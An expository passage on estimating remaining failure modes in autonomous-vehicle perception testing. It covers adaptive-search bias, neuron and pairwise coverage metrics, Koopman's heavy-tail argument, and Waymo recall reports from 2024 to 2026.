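An adaptive search usually tests near the failures it has already found, so few modes stay at one failure for long. Suppose a search finds a detector's low-sun failures, runs hundreds of tests around them and never tests the sun at 40 degrees, where there is a second cluster of failures. Every mode it has seen has many failures, so f₁ = 0 and the estimate is 0%.

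A search that rewards variety can cause the opposite error. A quality-diversity archive keeps one test per cell, so if testers treat each cell as a mode, every mode appears exactly once and f₁/n is 100%, however thorough the search was.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz examined this problem for fuzzing in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) and called it adaptive bias. They found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given error as it learns. They proposed new estimators that account for this change.

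For perception systems, the simplest remedy is to use only randomly drawn failures, but if a detector fails on one input in 100,000, collecting 200 failures takes about 20 million tests. A generator trained to imitate the natural distribution of failures, like the diffusion sampler, would need far fewer tests, but any mode missing from its output would also be missing from the estimate.

Restarting the search is an option that takes fewer resources. Suppose testers run the whole search 20 times from independent random starting points, and 6 modes appear in exactly one run. The same argument, with runs in place of failures, suggests that another run would find about 6/20 = 0.3 new modes. This works even if the search within each run is fully adaptive. The estimate can't account for modes that no run could find, such as those outside the input space or those that every run misses because of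 a badly chosen kernel.

### Counting active neurons

Some researchers measure how much of the network the tests have used, instead of studying the failures. In ordinary software, testers often report the share of code lines that their tests have run. This is useless for a neural network, because nearly every image runs the same lines. Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed counting neurons:

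neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which several networks for the same task disagree, and at the same time tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold and the network. Pei and colleagues report that all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), other experiments reached nearly 100% with 25 random inputs, and failures can still turn up at 100% coverage.

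Suppose one neuron responds to traffic cones and another to orange cars. One photograph of each would cover both neurons without testing a cone in front of an orange car. A test can't expose a bug in a line of code it never runs, so line coverage is at least necessary for finding the bug. But a network's mistakes usually come from many weights acting together, so there may be no faulty neuron to activate.

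Later measures are finer. One divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many the tests have reached. Another counts how often neurons' outputs fall outside that range, which might at least indicate unfamiliar inputs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates six such measures and applies it to TaxiNet as well as to image classifiers.

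Tests with higher coverage may not find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for varied neuron activity to existing attack algorithms. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions skewed towards particular classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had found little connection between coverage and a network's resistance to altered inputs.

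Defenders reply that coverage can still be useful alongside other measures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) was more favourable to coverage than the earlier critics, and found that neuron-based measures complement those that ignore the network's structure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also gives the defenders some support. It confirmed that coverage-guided searches find fewer defects than gradient-guided ones, but retraining on the gradient-guided failures did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found. The two kinds of search may therefore find different failures.

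*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies neuron coverage by analogy with code, where running more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem. A more basic problem is that no known formula converts "90% of neurons covered" into a number of missed failure modes or a probability of failure.

### Counting combinations of scene conditions

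Testers can also count combinations of conditions in the scenes themselves. Suppose they list ten conditions, such as the weather, the type of road and the colour of the nearest vehicle, with four values each. There are about a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs, so about 30 well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

The idea comes from ordinary software, where most bugs need only one or two particular settings to appear. Some perception failures also need only one or two conditions. TaxiNet's shadow problem needed a clear sky and an afternoon sun, so a test plan that covered every pair of conditions would have included that combination.

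But a test can include a pair and still miss a failure the pair causes. With 30 tests, each pair appears about twice on average. If a pair causes a failure in 10% of the scenes that contain it, two tests will miss it 81% of the time. The count also treats all pairs as equally important, however rarely they occur on the road, and it can't include a condition that nobody listed. Pair coverage is useful for noticing that nobody has tested snow at night, but even 100% coverage is weak evidence that few failure modes remain.

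### When thousands of rare modes share the risk

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, argues that some systems may have too many failure modes to repair one by one. He compares two vehicles that both meet an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles (Koopman, 2018). The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

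After a billion miles of testing, the first vehicle has met each kind of surprise about ten times, and engineers can repair them all. The second has also met about 1,000 surprises, but they cover only 1% of the kinds it can meet. Even if engineers repair all of those perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A real detector would probably have both common and rare modes. Suppose five common modes each cause 10 failures per million images, and 5,000 rare modes each cause 0.01. Each group then causes 50 failures per million. In each round, testers run a million new random images, and engineers fix every mode they see without breaking anything.

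| Round | Failures found | Modes repaired | Failures per million afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 55 | 49.5 |
| 2 | about 50 | about 49 | 49.0 |
| 3 | about 49 | about 49 | 48.5 |

The first round halves the failure rate, but each of the next two lowers it by only about 1%. Testers could have anticipated this slowdown from the Good-Turing estimate. About half of the first 100 failures belong to modes seen only once, so about half of the risk should come from unseen modes, even though testers have seen every common mode.

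*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy-tailed distribution could make it impossible to achieve safety only by driving the vehicle and fixing the failures that occur. In it, Koopman recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations.

The best objection to the example is that it assumes each repair removes only one mode. If 1,000 rare modes share a cause, such as too few night images in training, one repair might remove most of them. A guided search could also help. If it reached every rare mode 50 times as often as random testing does, a million tests would find about 39% of them instead of 1%. But a search usually learns from failures it has already seen, so it may not find unrelated modes nearly that much faster.

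The argument could be refuted. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one slide. To test the argument, a company would need to collect failures from ordinary driving, classify them into failure modes defined in advance, and measure failure rates before and after each repair. If few modes appeared only once, the risk would be concentrated in familiar modes, and repairing them should greatly reduce it.

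The failure rate after a repair is probably the better test, since it doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the failures. If the detector in the table had 20 failures in the second million images instead of about 50, the repairs must have reached many modes that nobody had seen. If the rate kept falling sharply over several rounds, that would refute the claim that one-by-one repairs have stopped working. Dreossi and colleagues found that search times grew, which is mildly encouraging, but a generator with 14 settings leaves out most of what could make up a heavy tail on real roads.

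Large fleets are beginning to drive enough to provide such data. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to drive a billion miles, though the fleet has grown since.

Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, still thinks there are too many unusual cases to train on them all, and proposes that remote human assistants handle many of them. The slides also give an example of how this can fail, the remote assistant's wrong answer in the January 2026 school-bus case.

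### Perception failures on the road

Failures in service are closer to random draws from the conditions of use than the failures a search finds, but companies publish few of them in detail. The main official sources in the US are the recall reports that manufacturers submit to NHTSA. These can't settle the heavy-tail question, because a failure that happens only once will rarely lead to a recall.

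One recall concerned Waymo cars that hit chains and gates across the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the collisions resulted from how the software detected or responded to these barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions. Waymo later reported nine more, and none of the 16 caused injuries. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the investigation began.

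Waymo rolled out the final update to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. It reports that the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions but gives no figures. The last collision on its list happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't say whether that car had the new software. The repair may well have worked, but the report doesn't contain enough information to check.

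The evidence on freeway construction zones is less favourable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report gives two possible reasons for the Bay Area cases: the software didn't recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception failure, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning failure.

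Waymo updated both functions in June and resumed freeway driving, but between 1 October and 6 November its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The June update may have fixed the particular errors that caused the spring incidents, but it did not solve the broader problem.

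California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or injury.

A second recall on the same day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This could have been a perception failure, if the software lost track of the officer, or a planning failure, if the software was still tracking the officer but the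 car drove on anyway. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, too recently to judge whether the fix has worked.

### Failures that a better detector would not have prevented

In the school-bus recall, by contrast, the software had long had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus.

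The detector could have passed every test of whether it recognised the bus. Searching the previous release wouldn't have found the problem either, because that release didn't combine the old feature with the new predictions. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.

Reuters reports that NHTSA will also use its review to try to establish what caused the incidents that happened after the repair. The causes may differ, since the January incident involved a remote assistant's mistake.

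In another planning failure, in April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps cars away from places and weather with a high flood risk. This may prevent accidents, but the software's response to floodwater stays the same until Waymo finishes the permanent remedy.

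In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counts three quick fixes, for floods, school buses and construction zones, that did not prevent further incidents. Waymo calls the November recalls standard steps in refining its technology and, according to Rivers, claims that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Koopman and Waymo could both be right, since a car can crash rarely and still repeat a mistake that could eventually kill a construction worker.

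None of this shows how well Waymo's failure search worked. All four recall reports leave the field for the cause blank or mark it "not reported", though some explain the fault elsewhere. They don't state whether Waymo had simulated closed ramps, coned-off lanes or chains across driveways before the incidents, or, if it had, how often the software failed. The school-bus report mentions "successful validation" of the repair but not the number or kind of tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the input space lacked these scenes, the search never reached them, or testers saw the failures but underestimated how often they would happen on the road.
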